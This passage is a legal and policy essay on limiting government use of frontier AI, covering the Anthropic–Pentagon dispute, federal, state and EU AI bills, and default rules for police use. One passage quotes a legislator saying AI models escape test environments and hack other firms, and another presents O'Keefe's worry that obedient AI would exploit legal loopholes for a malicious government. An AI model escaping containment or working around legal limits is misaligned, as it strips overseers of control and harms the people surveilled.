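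Both rulings can stand because they concern different decisions. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government made the same point to the D.C. Circuit in September, calling the two labels "distinct agency actions". The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. It did not revive the president's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The two courts do disagree about why the government acted, and a higher court may have to settle that.

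On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. The Pentagon had said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

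Neither court decided whether the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support would be lawful. Lin also did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech, as Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. A final victory for Anthropic might therefore protect companies that criticize the government but leave the legal gap unchanged.

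### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon as the department was cutting ties with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo described in Lin's ruling, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". That is a competitor's opinion, given on the day his company fell out with its largest government customer, and it does not establish what OpenAI agreed to.

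Anthropic's two bans applied whether or not the law allowed the use, but a customer's promise to obey the law gives a supplier no protection where the law is silent. A technical safeguard can block a lawful use, but the supplier may be unable to maintain it once the model is running on a customer's classified network.

Competition also weakens contractual limits. If one supplier insists on banning a use, the government can buy from another. Several trade associations told Lin's court that their members now feared similar punishment without any prior "findings or process", which gives those members a reason to accept the government's terms.

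### What Congress has proposed

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act of 2026 partly in response to the dispute. It would prohibit AI-aided mass surveillance of American individuals or groups, according to BGR. It would also prohibit AI from using lethal force without human input or launching a nuclear weapon on its own. A ban on "mass" surveillance would need to define the term carefully, because an agency could say that using a model to compile detailed profiles one at a time does not count.

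Slotkin hoped to start a debate on AI contracts in the annual defense bill, which often carries other defense measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the bill.

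Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is more precise. It would forbid the Defense Department from using AI to "acquire, collect, ingest, retain, query, correlate, analyze, or disseminate" information about Americans in the United States for listed purposes, including identifying a person across datasets, tracking their movements, mapping their associations, giving them a risk score and keeping a dossier on them.

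This wording deals with the main gap directly. It covers analysis as well as collection, and it applies however the department obtained the data. The mosque example would fall under it. But other parts of the bill would give a department lawyer something to work with:

- The last item on the list, selecting a person for investigation, ends with an exception for activity that is "expressly authorized by Federal law" and has a documented reason. As printed, the exception belongs to that item alone. A lawyer could argue that it must cover the whole list, since a department that may investigate a person surely may find out who the person is.
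- The ban does not apply to counterintelligence or force protection work "to identify, assess, or warn of" a specific and credible threat to the department's personnel or "covered assets". The bill does not define covered assets. An analyst could also scan a whole town's data in order to identify a specific threat.
- Another provision says the department may not use AI "solely on the basis of" activity that the Constitution protects, such as worship or protest. In the 1994 law on phone surveillance, the same adverb let prosecutors add a second source of authority. Here they would only need a second reason.
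- The rule on purchased data forbids using AI to analyze it for the "primary purpose of circumventing otherwise applicable" legal protections. An agency will nearly always have another main purpose, such as finding spies. And where no law protects purchased data, there is no protection to circumvent.

The last weakness matters less for Americans at home, because the main ban already covers purchased data about them. The main ban leaves out Americans abroad, so the weaker rule may be the only one in the bill that applies to them.

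The most serious problem is in section 3, which lists "domestic person-based analysis described in section 6(a)(2)" among the high-consequence uses of AI that a senior official may approve after testing and legal review. Section 6 restricts that same analysis. Section 3 is most sensibly read as adding safeguards to the few uses that section 6 still allows, but a lawyer could argue that Congress is unlikely to have created an approval process for something it meant to forbid. The bill has no non-authorization clause to rule out this argument for implied permission.

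S. 4656 restricts autonomous weapons more tightly than surveillance. The department could field an autonomous weapon outside the listed exceptions only after Congress passed a resolution naming the system and its mission, and that approval would expire after three years. The surveillance provisions do not require a vote by Congress.

The bill would not let anyone sue over a violation of the surveillance ban. Its restrictions would bind the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, but not the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which could run the same model on the same purchased data under existing law.

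## Finding the passages in a frontier AI rule that could be read as a grant of power

The approval process in S. 4656 gives a Defense Department lawyer an argument that Congress probably didn't intend. Laws aimed at AI companies can contain similar passages, which drafters can easily miss because they are thinking about the companies. The first drafting step is therefore to read the text as an agency's lawyer would, looking for any sentence that could give a public body more power.

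Drafters can check a sentence by comparing what an agency may legally do with and without it. An agency that needs a statute to act, such as the Commerce Department, gains most from implied permission, while a city police force gains more if the law removes a limit set by state law.

### The checklist

1. **Powers to inspect models, weights or user logs.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run the model. The risky wording is "all records" or "any information" with no stated purpose. A lawyer could argue that a regulator who lawfully holds users' conversations may search them for evidence of crime.
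2. **Sharing of reports between agencies.** Look for "appropriate agencies", "need to know" and "may transmit". Without a limit on secondary use, a safety report can become an investigator's lead.
3. **Approval or licensing.** "Approved for use" and "authorized for deployment" are riskier than "approved for release". A regulator decides whether a model is too dangerous to put on the market, and an agency then treats the decision as permission to use the model for anything.
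4. **Exemptions for government or security users.** Typical phrases are "lawful activity" and "does not apply to national security systems". These relieve someone of a duty, but a lawyer could argue that legislators thought about the government's use and accepted it.
5. **Emergency powers.** "Any measures necessary" and "direct" go further than "suspend". A power to stop a dangerous model should not double as a power to take it over.
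6. **Preemption that removes state limits on police use.** Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A clause covering any state law "relating to" AI models could reach limits on police such as Maine's.

### The case for letting a regulator look

A drafter could remove much of the risk by deleting the inspection and sharing powers, but a regulator without them could not detect danger. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders see it, and during that time the regulator would have to rely on what the company told it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape test environments and hack other firms (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

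People inside the industry have asked for some of this oversight. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing that development requires measuring it, and a press release from Rep. Whitesides's office cites the statement in support of a bill that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to monitor how far AI systems can improve themselves.

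There are also good reasons to let the regulator share what it learns. If tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator must be able to warn the agencies that guard against such weapons. If people are about to die, police need to know within hours.

A regulator who studies how a model behaves rarely needs to know who its users are. Evaluators can run their own tests and ask for misuse statistics or logs without names. They need identities mainly when they investigate a particular incident. A clause that grants access to "all records" covers both kinds of request, so the drafter has to separate them.

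### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and protect whistleblowers.

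SB 53 does well against the checklist. It creates no licensing scheme and gives the state no power to inspect models, read logs or take emergency control of a model. An incident report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. In its findings, the California Legislature said it intended "to create more transparency" and stressed the care that developers must take. Washington's facial recognition law, by contrast, opened with findings about what agencies would be allowed to do.

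The preemption clause is also narrow. It overrides recent city and county rules only where they regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city can still bar its police from using a model.

The act has few provisions on the state's own use of AI, apart from plans for a public computing cluster, and it leaves police use to other law. Two passages could still be read as a grant of power. The first lets the Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general pass incident reports to the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but not to users' privacy. The office also helps run the state's threat assessment center, where police share intelligence. A lawyer could argue that a police force is an appropriate agency regardless of why it wants the report. However,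 the reports are too brief to reveal much about users.

The second concerns federal customers. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The clause cannot give a federal agency any power, because a state legislature lacks the authority to do so. But a contractor could argue that secrecy terms in an "any lawful use" deal override its duty to publish. If that argument succeeded, the public would have less information about government deployments.

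New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks California's law. Developers will report safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. The act regulates developers, so it does not change the powers of New York's police.

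The new office inside that department matters most for this checklist. It can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A later rule could expand what developers report or who receives the reports without another vote in the legislature, and the department's lawyers could defend it as part of running the reporting system. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. If it does, New York's protections for a report may depend on a federal text. California's act has a similar provision.

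### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

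The inspection power is wide. The Commission may request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording would cover model weights. But each request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Article 78 requires the authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. American drafters could copy the deletion rule, which directly addresses secondary use.

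EU institutions have only the powers that the treaties and EU laws give them, so the Commission gains no power where the Act is silent. Regulating a system under the Act does not mean approving its use, as one recital makes explicit. The Act also leaves national security to the member states.

Article 78 provides that its confidentiality rules do not affect the exchange of information between authorities, or anyone's duty to provide information under national criminal law. On its face, this preserves existing duties and creates no new ones. A prosecutor could still cite it when asking for material that a provider gathered for the Commission.

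The other passage is in the Act's first recital, which describes the law as preventing member states from imposing "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorizes them. Because Article 5 expressly lets states adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification, an interior ministry could argue that stricter national laws on other police uses of AI are barred. I expect that argument to fail, since recitals are not binding on their own and national constitutions still govern the police, but a government that prefers not to restrict its police could find it convenient.

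### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the July text, and the revision may have changed some of its wording.

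The July bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and receive the reports.

The bill is fairly well protected because it gives access to private auditors and verifiers rather than to officials. They may see all records and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work, which ties the access to a purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors this design because it draws on the industry's own specialists and lets the Commerce Department step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. However, the bill lets developers impose confidentiality rules on verifiers only to protect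 trade secrets and business information, and does not list users' privacy as a reason.

The sharing provisions are looser:

- The Under Secretary must limit access to incident and risk reports to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". The bill does not tie that need to AI safety, so an investigator looking into an unrelated crime could claim to have one.
- The limit applies to reports submitted under one subsection. A different subsection requires developers to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of documents they publish with redactions, and the limit does not mention those.
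- State attorneys general, who are also prosecutors, may opt in to receive the incident and risk reports. The opt-in provision sets no limit on how they use them. The June predecessor went further and offered them all non-public information from the transparency, auditing and verification provisions, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).
- The Under Secretary can add to the required contents of an incident report by regulation. A regulation could ask for the names of users.

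The bill also requires developers to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That duty is easy to justify and has a clear trigger, so it needs only a limit on what the agency may do with the report.

Like SB 53, the bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers therefore don't have to assess risks from that activity, and whether it is lawful depends on other laws. An agency lawyer could still argue that Congress considered federal use of frontier models and chose not to restrict it. Another provision lets developers who deploy a model confidentially for security reasons delay publishing a safety report, as long as the Under Secretary receives the report. The lawyer could cite that as proof that Congress expected and accepted secret deployments.

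The exemption may also limit the emergency power. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, one of the bill's main powers would let the Secretary of Commerce order developers to suspend or restrict a model, even for use inside the company. The trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk, which by definition excludes lawful federal activity. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Secretary may cut off the public's access to a model but has no ground for stopping a federal agency from using it.

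Approval is a smaller problem because the government would license the verifiers, not the models, and a verifier would judge only whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That judgment has no bearing on whether police may use the model to profile people, though a salesperson could easily imply that it does.

Preemption has changed the most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June predecessor would have overridden state laws for three years, and a commentary from the legal think tank LawAI objected to its breadth. The July bill's preemption covered transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that states could still regulate deployment. A state ban on police use would probably have survived, but a state law requiring developers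 to disclose what police ask their models to do might not have, because it is a transparency rule. The current version does not override stronger state laws, so that problem has largely gone.

### Licenses and embedded evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service's copy of the press release. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would carry out the checks. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Don Beyer, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues compare what the bills would require of developers but do not discuss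 limits on the government's own use of AI.

MONITOR's license is the part most likely to be read as a grant of power. A license that certifies only that a developer may release the model leaves every customer's powers unchanged, and this narrow wording has no drawback. But if the license approves the model for "use" or "deployment", a department that buys AI for "any lawful use" could present the license as the government's own finding that the model suits the task.

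A licensing power also gives the executive leverage even if courts read the law narrowly. Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused two uses of Claude. Under a licensing law, an administration in a similar dispute could delay the company's next model. The law would need fixed criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal to make that difficult.

The inspection problem is most serious in the SAFE AI Act. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, evaluators have to get it to try, and their results would interest an intelligence agency that does the same. This connection is plausible because in 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a testing task force that included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. A lawyer could argue that the evaluators obtained the results lawfully and that any other agency may use them.

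Evidence of ordinary crime could reach prosecutors the same way. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that let police inspect vehicle-dismantling yards without a warrant. Officers had found stolen cars at a yard, and prosecutors charged its owner. The ruling covers "closely regulated" industries. AI development may not be one yet, but permanent government evaluators in every major company would help the government argue that it had become one.

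Direct testing has an advantage over FRONTIER's design, because a verifier that a company hires and pays has a reason to please that company. To keep direct testing from being read as a grant of power, a rule can restrict what evaluators may see and what other agencies may do with their findings, and forbid evaluators from working for an intelligence or police agency at the same time.

Other parts of the draft are safer than they look. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. That is a large power over industry, but it only restrains companies and would give police nothing to use. The proposal would also leave room for stricter state laws, since Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling". The emergency power needs more care because it would apply almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. Its limits therefore have to be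 in the emergency clause itself.

### Results

| Text | Most exposed passage | What an agency lawyer could argue | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Sharing of incident reports with "appropriate state agencies" | Police may receive reports for any purpose | No inspection, licensing or emergency power; brief reports; narrow preemption |
| RAISE Act | Rulemaking by the new office | A rule can widen reporting and sharing | Duties fall on developers; the law closely tracks California's |
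| EU AI Act | Exceptions to confidentiality; first recital on national restrictions | Prosecutors may ask for the material; states may not add limits on police | Stated purpose for each request; strict necessity; deletion |
| FRONTIER Act (July wording) | "Need to know"; opt-in by state attorneys general; exclusion of lawful federal activity | Any investigator may need a report; Congress accepted federal use | Private verifiers hold the access; the revised bill keeps stronger state laws |
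| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | An approved model is fit for any government use | Independent organizations do the checks; stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Other agencies may use whatever evaluators lawfully learn | Stronger state laws survive; limits on growth bind only companies |

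## Choosing what the law's silence will mean

After a drafter has repaired the passages that an agency could read as a grant of power, a frontier AI bill may contain almost nothing about government use. Other law then decides what agencies may do. A city police force can usually go ahead, while an ordinary federal agency has to find a statute. The next step is to choose this default rule deliberately, at least for the uses that could do the most damage. Legislators have four main choices:

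- Leave agencies free to use AI until a court objects.
- Let them use it if they meet stated conditions.
- Forbid a use until a legislature or another public body approves it.
- Ban a use outright.

One bill can apply different rules to different uses.

### Waiting for a court to object

Most American police forces already work on this basis, which Ferguson (2021) calls the "trust lens" in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*. Companies invent a tool, and police buy it and work out good practice themselves because they are the experts.

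There are serious arguments for trusting the police with new tools. Officers learn what a tool can do by using it, and a legislature that votes before anyone has tried it is partly guessing. Publishing the details may help suspects avoid detection. Delay can also hurt people, since a force waiting two years for approval cannot use the tool to find a missing child. Ferguson, a law professor, looked at how trust worked in Los Angeles and Chicago and still judges it inadequate.

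The plan also depends on what courts do. Kerr (2004), in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, disputed the popular view that courts should lead when technology threatens privacy. His example was *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police had aimed a crude thermal camera at a house. The Supreme Court wrote a broad rule for devices "not in general use", partly to cover technologies not yet invented. In a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr argued that courts should rule modestly while a technology is changing, because statutes have institutional advantages in protecting privacy. His later work relies mainly on analogy, applying older rules to digital settings where possible, according to the review *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*.

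Kerr's argument is about who should write the rules. It does not require leaving police unrestricted until someone writes them, but that is what happens if judges hold back and legislators do nothing. Congress still has not passed a warrant requirement for cell-site simulators.

Meanwhile, officers have to interpret old laws for themselves. For *Surveillance arbitration in the era of digital policing*, Fussey and Sandhu (2020) interviewed 57 people involved in digital surveillance at four large UK police forces between 2017 and 2019. Many worked under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which Parliament passed before Facebook existed. One member of a social media unit said the rules for watching a suspect's house were clear, but that repeatedly checking the suspect's posts was a matter of judgment.

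Some officers took the uncertainty as permission. "I will happily gather whatever I bloody well can," said one who collected data from suspects' accounts. The head of a gang unit described colleagues who searched suspects' Facebook pages from their own computers, off the record. Others held back, usually because they feared punishment or too much data rather than out of concern for privacy. A detective inspector complained that colleagues would not tell him what data they could get, because "People might find out. We might be criticized."

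The researchers found interviewees through earlier contacts and did not count how many took each view, so the study cannot show which reaction is more common. It does show that unclear law has no single effect. Two officers in the same force may treat the same gap in opposite ways, so a suspect's privacy can depend on which officer has the case. One interviewee wanted guidance from court rulings, but only from cases where someone else had got into trouble.

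Some interviewees also defended mass collection by saying that nobody could read all the data. "We don't have the time to look at it all," one cybercrime investigator said. That was true at the time, but a frontier model can now read the whole collection.

### Regulating a tool or banning it

The usual compromise is to permit use under conditions. A bill in the New York State Assembly (2025) would require police to list the AI they use in criminal investigations and publish a policy for it. Washington's facial recognition law and Hesse's rewritten police power also permit use within limits, and Britain's planned statute probably will. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a guide for police leaders, reports that federal rules are largely voluntary and that the state rules filling the gap are fragmented.

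Supporters of conditions think bans sacrifice too many benefits. When Portland, Oregon, was considering a ban on facial recognition by city agencies, Ashley Johnson, who writes for a technology policy think tank, called it an overreaction in *Portland Can Address Facial Recognition Technology Concerns Without Banning* (2020). She wanted the city to address specific concerns and keep the benefits. Portland went on to restrict private businesses too. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, describes the city's rules for places open to the public, which make exceptions for purposes such as unlocking a personal device.

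Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger take the opposite view in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*. Ferguson sums up this position as "a dystopia with thoughtful regulation is still a dystopia." Hartzog and Selinger call facial recognition the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented. They argue that even harmless uses accustom people to it, and that current American laws speed the slide toward mass surveillance. They would not make an exception for emergencies, because they expect people who accept the exception to accept routine use later.

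British experience gives their worry some support, since London's police scanned far more people after rewriting their policies than South Wales police did in their trials. But the rules may not have caused the growth. New Orleans officers received live alerts for about two years despite a local law meant to restrict such searches. Police in both places wanted the technology, and better rules may have made its use less harmful as well as more acceptable.

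Bans have also been hard to keep in place. Virginia passed one of the country's strictest facial recognition bans in 2021, and the same lawmakers soon decided to lift it, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it*. In 2019 California stopped police from using facial recognition with body cameras, but only for three years. Phil Ting, a co-sponsor, told reporters that he could not get a longer ban. Governing reports that a bid to renew the law failed by two votes. "We actually have no safeguards," Ting said in March 2023. He then proposed letting police use the technology under restrictions, because he doubted that another ban would pass.

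When California's moratorium ended, police were again free to do what it had prohibited. A ban likewise leaves them free to use any tool it does not name. The Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* reports that fifteen states have limited or banned some police uses of the technology, but software that tracks people by their clothing usually falls outside such laws. A list of bans therefore cannot cover the unforeseen uses of a general-purpose model.

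### Approval before use

The remaining choice is to forbid a use until someone accountable to the public approves it. Friedman and Ponomarenko argue that this should be the rule for policing generally. A court reviewing a search asks whether the Constitution allowed it, not whether the method works, what harm it does or whether the results justify the cost, which are ordinary questions for other agencies. Friedman and Ponomarenko would accept approval through legislation or through public rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and invites comments. *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, by the same scholars, calls this "front-end" accountability. They accept that review after the event is sometimes the better tool.

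The Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework* (2025), a preliminary draft from the group Friedman directs at New York University's law school, turns the idea into something close to a model law. It covers AI that police use to investigate crime or respond to incidents if the system can, for example, identify or track people, predict their behavior or analyze evidence. Using such a system without authorization would be unlawful. Police would also need authorization to use someone else's system or its data, a requirement that would have covered the private camera network in New Orleans.

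The Policing Project framework describes four ways to authorize a system. The state legislature could approve it for every police force, or a city council could approve it locally. The legislature could also approve a broad category, such as biometric tools, and let a regulator decide on particular products. Or it could let each police agency decide on products itself, perhaps after public notice and comment.

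The framework's weak point is that it lets agencies authorize their own tools. A police chief who can approve any "predictive" tool after a comment period has almost as much freedom as the framework was meant to remove. The regulator could also waive parts of the required assessment, for instance when completing it would seriously obstruct critical operations. Small forces may need some flexibility, but a drafter who wants approval to be an effective check should give the decision to a body that will not use the tool.

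The framework would prohibit highly intrusive uses with no legitimate police purpose, possibly including inferring someone's religion. It would require a warrant for intrusive uses with a legitimate purpose, and safeguards for the rest, such as limits on how much data an officer may search and how long the force may keep it.

States are free to adopt such a scheme. The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* points out that the White House's March 2026 plan for overriding state AI laws keeps the December 2025 executive order's exemption for a state's own use of AI and names law enforcement as one such use. Hung recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI rules for ten years.

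Ferguson's "tyrant test" can help drafters decide how strict approval should be. Under it, legislators assume that officials will abuse a new power and work backwards from there. He models it on the Fourth Amendment because its framers feared a powerful central government. The test allows some surveillance technology, but only if legislatures, courts, local communities and individuals with enforceable rights can all check its use. A drafter applying it would ask what the least trustworthy future official could do with a clause.

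### O'Keefe's proposal for the federal government

Cullen O'Keefe has worked out an approval rule for federal agencies that use advanced AI. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary for LawAI, compares it to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. It would work as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where abuse would be most dangerous. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
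2. Congress prohibits the use of AI for these functions unless a statute explicitly authorizes it.
3. Congress approves some categories in advance. One is less dangerous systems, possibly including narrow AI. Another is development and testing, with a generous budget so that vendors take part despite the risk of rejection.
4. For anything else, the president sends Congress a detailed request. It describes the system, its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes the agency may make.
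5. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and passes an ordinary law, which the president signs. The law could include an expiry date, or cancel the approval if the agency breaks a safeguard.
6. The prohibition stays in force for every other system.
7. Officials who willfully break it, and vendors who willfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe's main worry is the loss of human employees as a check on the president. A civil servant can refuse an illegal order and may fear prosecution. An obedient AI system would not refuse or fear prosecution, and it could eventually do the work of a whole department. Requiring such systems to obey the law would help, but O'Keefe points out that no set of laws covers everything and that a capable system would find the loopholes.

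His example is a system that combines data the government already holds or can lawfully get, including purchased data, intelligence, public security footage and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of unnoticed crimes, some of them serious. But a malicious government could use it to search every record of its opponents while ignoring its friends. Defendants rarely succeed in arguing that prosecutors singled them out, so a court would be unlikely to stop this afterwards.

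Under current law, an agency could build much of this system without asking Congress. Under O'Keefe's default, it could build and test a prototype but could use it on real cases only after Congress voted to allow it. The default would also change what an "any lawful use" contract permits, since a protected use would stay unlawful until Congress approved it.

The exemptions need more work. Facial recognition software and PredPol were both narrow systems, so a blanket approval for narrow AI could exempt most of the police tools that have caused trouble so far. O'Keefe would exempt narrow tools because they are unlikely to replace many civil servants. That reason addresses his concern about obedient machines but not the concern about privacy.

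Testing is another way around the rule. Chicago's police, for example, described their list of likely shooters as "experimental research". O'Keefe accepts that "testing" needs a careful definition. The Policing Project's framework has a useful one for its regulatory "sandbox", a supervised program for developing new tools. No one may use a system in the sandbox for a criminal investigation or prosecution.

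### Gridlock

O'Keefe considers the state of Congress perhaps the most compelling objection to his plan. Members would have to judge complicated technology at a time of deep partisan division, and they might never vote on useful systems. He replies that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He also notes that early Congresses made decisions this specific, setting troop numbers and daily rations, and that members still involve themselves in major defense purchases.

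O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO) to give Congress its own experts. It would have separate majority and minority staff, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers for classified systems. It would use evaluations from the executive branch but would need the skill to check them. He admits that the office alone is unlikely to wake Congress "from its current slumber".

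These replies show that Congress could do the job, but not that it would. Defense purchases bring jobs to members' districts, and few voters will reward a member for studying the safeguards on an intelligence system. A better defense is that gridlock exists under every default, and the default determines who needs Congress to act. At present, it is the people under surveillance, many of whom do not know that anyone is watching them. Under O'Keefe's rule, it would be the agency, which knows what its system does, has the test results and can send officials to explain them.

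Public safety would still suffer. A system that could identify trafficking victims might go unused for years because of an unrelated budget dispute.

Congress could also suddenly approve too much. It passed the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and the words "signaling information" later supported the use of cell-site simulators. After another attack, Congress could approve "AI systems for counterterrorism" in a single line. That would be worse than silence, because a president has the most power in Justice Jackson's scheme when acting with Congress's express approval. O'Keefe wants specific requests, but he acknowledges that today's Congress cannot control what a later one approves.

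### The Posse Comitatus Act as a precedent

O'Keefe cites the Posse Comitatus Act as a familiar law with this structure. Since 1878 it has been a crime to use the Army to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. The Act now covers the other main armed services too. The word "expressly" makes it much harder for a government lawyer to rely on implied permission.

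The exceptions are wide, though. The Insurrection Act lets the president send troops, without a vote in Congress, when he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. Other statutes let the military lend police equipment and give them information it collects during normal operations.

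An AI version with similar exceptions would do little. A president who could lift the prohibition by declaring an emergency would not need to ask Congress for approval. The information exception would be especially damaging, because an agency needs data rather than soldiers to profile people. O'Keefe's plan is stricter because it requires approval for each system. A drafter who borrows from the older Act should omit its standing exceptions.

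### Matching the default to the use

It would be absurd to require approval before every state use of AI, but some uses are too dangerous to leave until a court rules on them. Whether a use needs prior approval should depend on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether anyone would see it afterwards. O'Keefe similarly reserves approval mainly for functions that threaten the constitutional order and leave few remedies after the fact.

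Whether affected people can discover an error probably deserves more weight than it gets. Alain Vizcay Osorio knew about his arrest and could sue, while bystanders did not know that their phones had connected to a cell-site simulator. Courts can correct errors that people discover, so a permissive default is more reasonable for those errors.

These defaults for a police force's use of a frontier model would follow:

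| Use | Worst likely harm | Could anyone reverse it? | Would anyone notice? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling patrol shifts | Wasted hours | Yes | Yes, the officers | Free use |
| Drafting reports from body-camera footage | A false account in a prosecution | Often, if the force keeps the footage | Yes, if the defense learns that AI wrote the draft | Conditions |
| Joining records to find unknown crimes | Selective prosecution of opponents | Rarely | Seldom, because nobody sees whom the system ignored | Approval for each system |
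| Inferring people's religion from their records | A list for persecution | No | Seldom | Ban |

Some tools would fall under more than one default. Searching for one robbery suspect's face may lead to a wrongful arrest, which the person will notice and can challenge. Identifying everyone in a photograph of a protest may have no visible result, even though it gives police a list of names. Conditions may be enough for the robbery search, but the protest search needs prior approval or a ban. The default should therefore depend on what officers do with a tool, especially when the tool is a general-purpose model that can run both searches.

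## Writing clauses that deny implied authority

If a legislature decides that police need approval before they identify everyone at a protest, its law also has to address other powers that police might cite instead. Drafters have three kinds of clause for this. A non-authorization clause provides that nothing in a law authorizes a stated action. An exclusivity clause provides that a stated procedure is the only lawful way to do something. A clear-statement rule provides that a power exists only if a statute expressly grants it. Congress has used versions of all three against presidents and their agencies, with mixed results. Government lawyers have publicly explained how they got around some of these clauses, so drafters can see which wording failed.

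### Three clauses and their gaps

A non-authorization clause for a frontier AI bill could read:

> Except as section [the regulator's powers] expressly provides, nothing in this Act authorizes a public body to use an AI model, or to obtain, share or analyze information about a person. No duty, condition, exemption, approval, report or payment under this Act is evidence that the legislature permits such a use.

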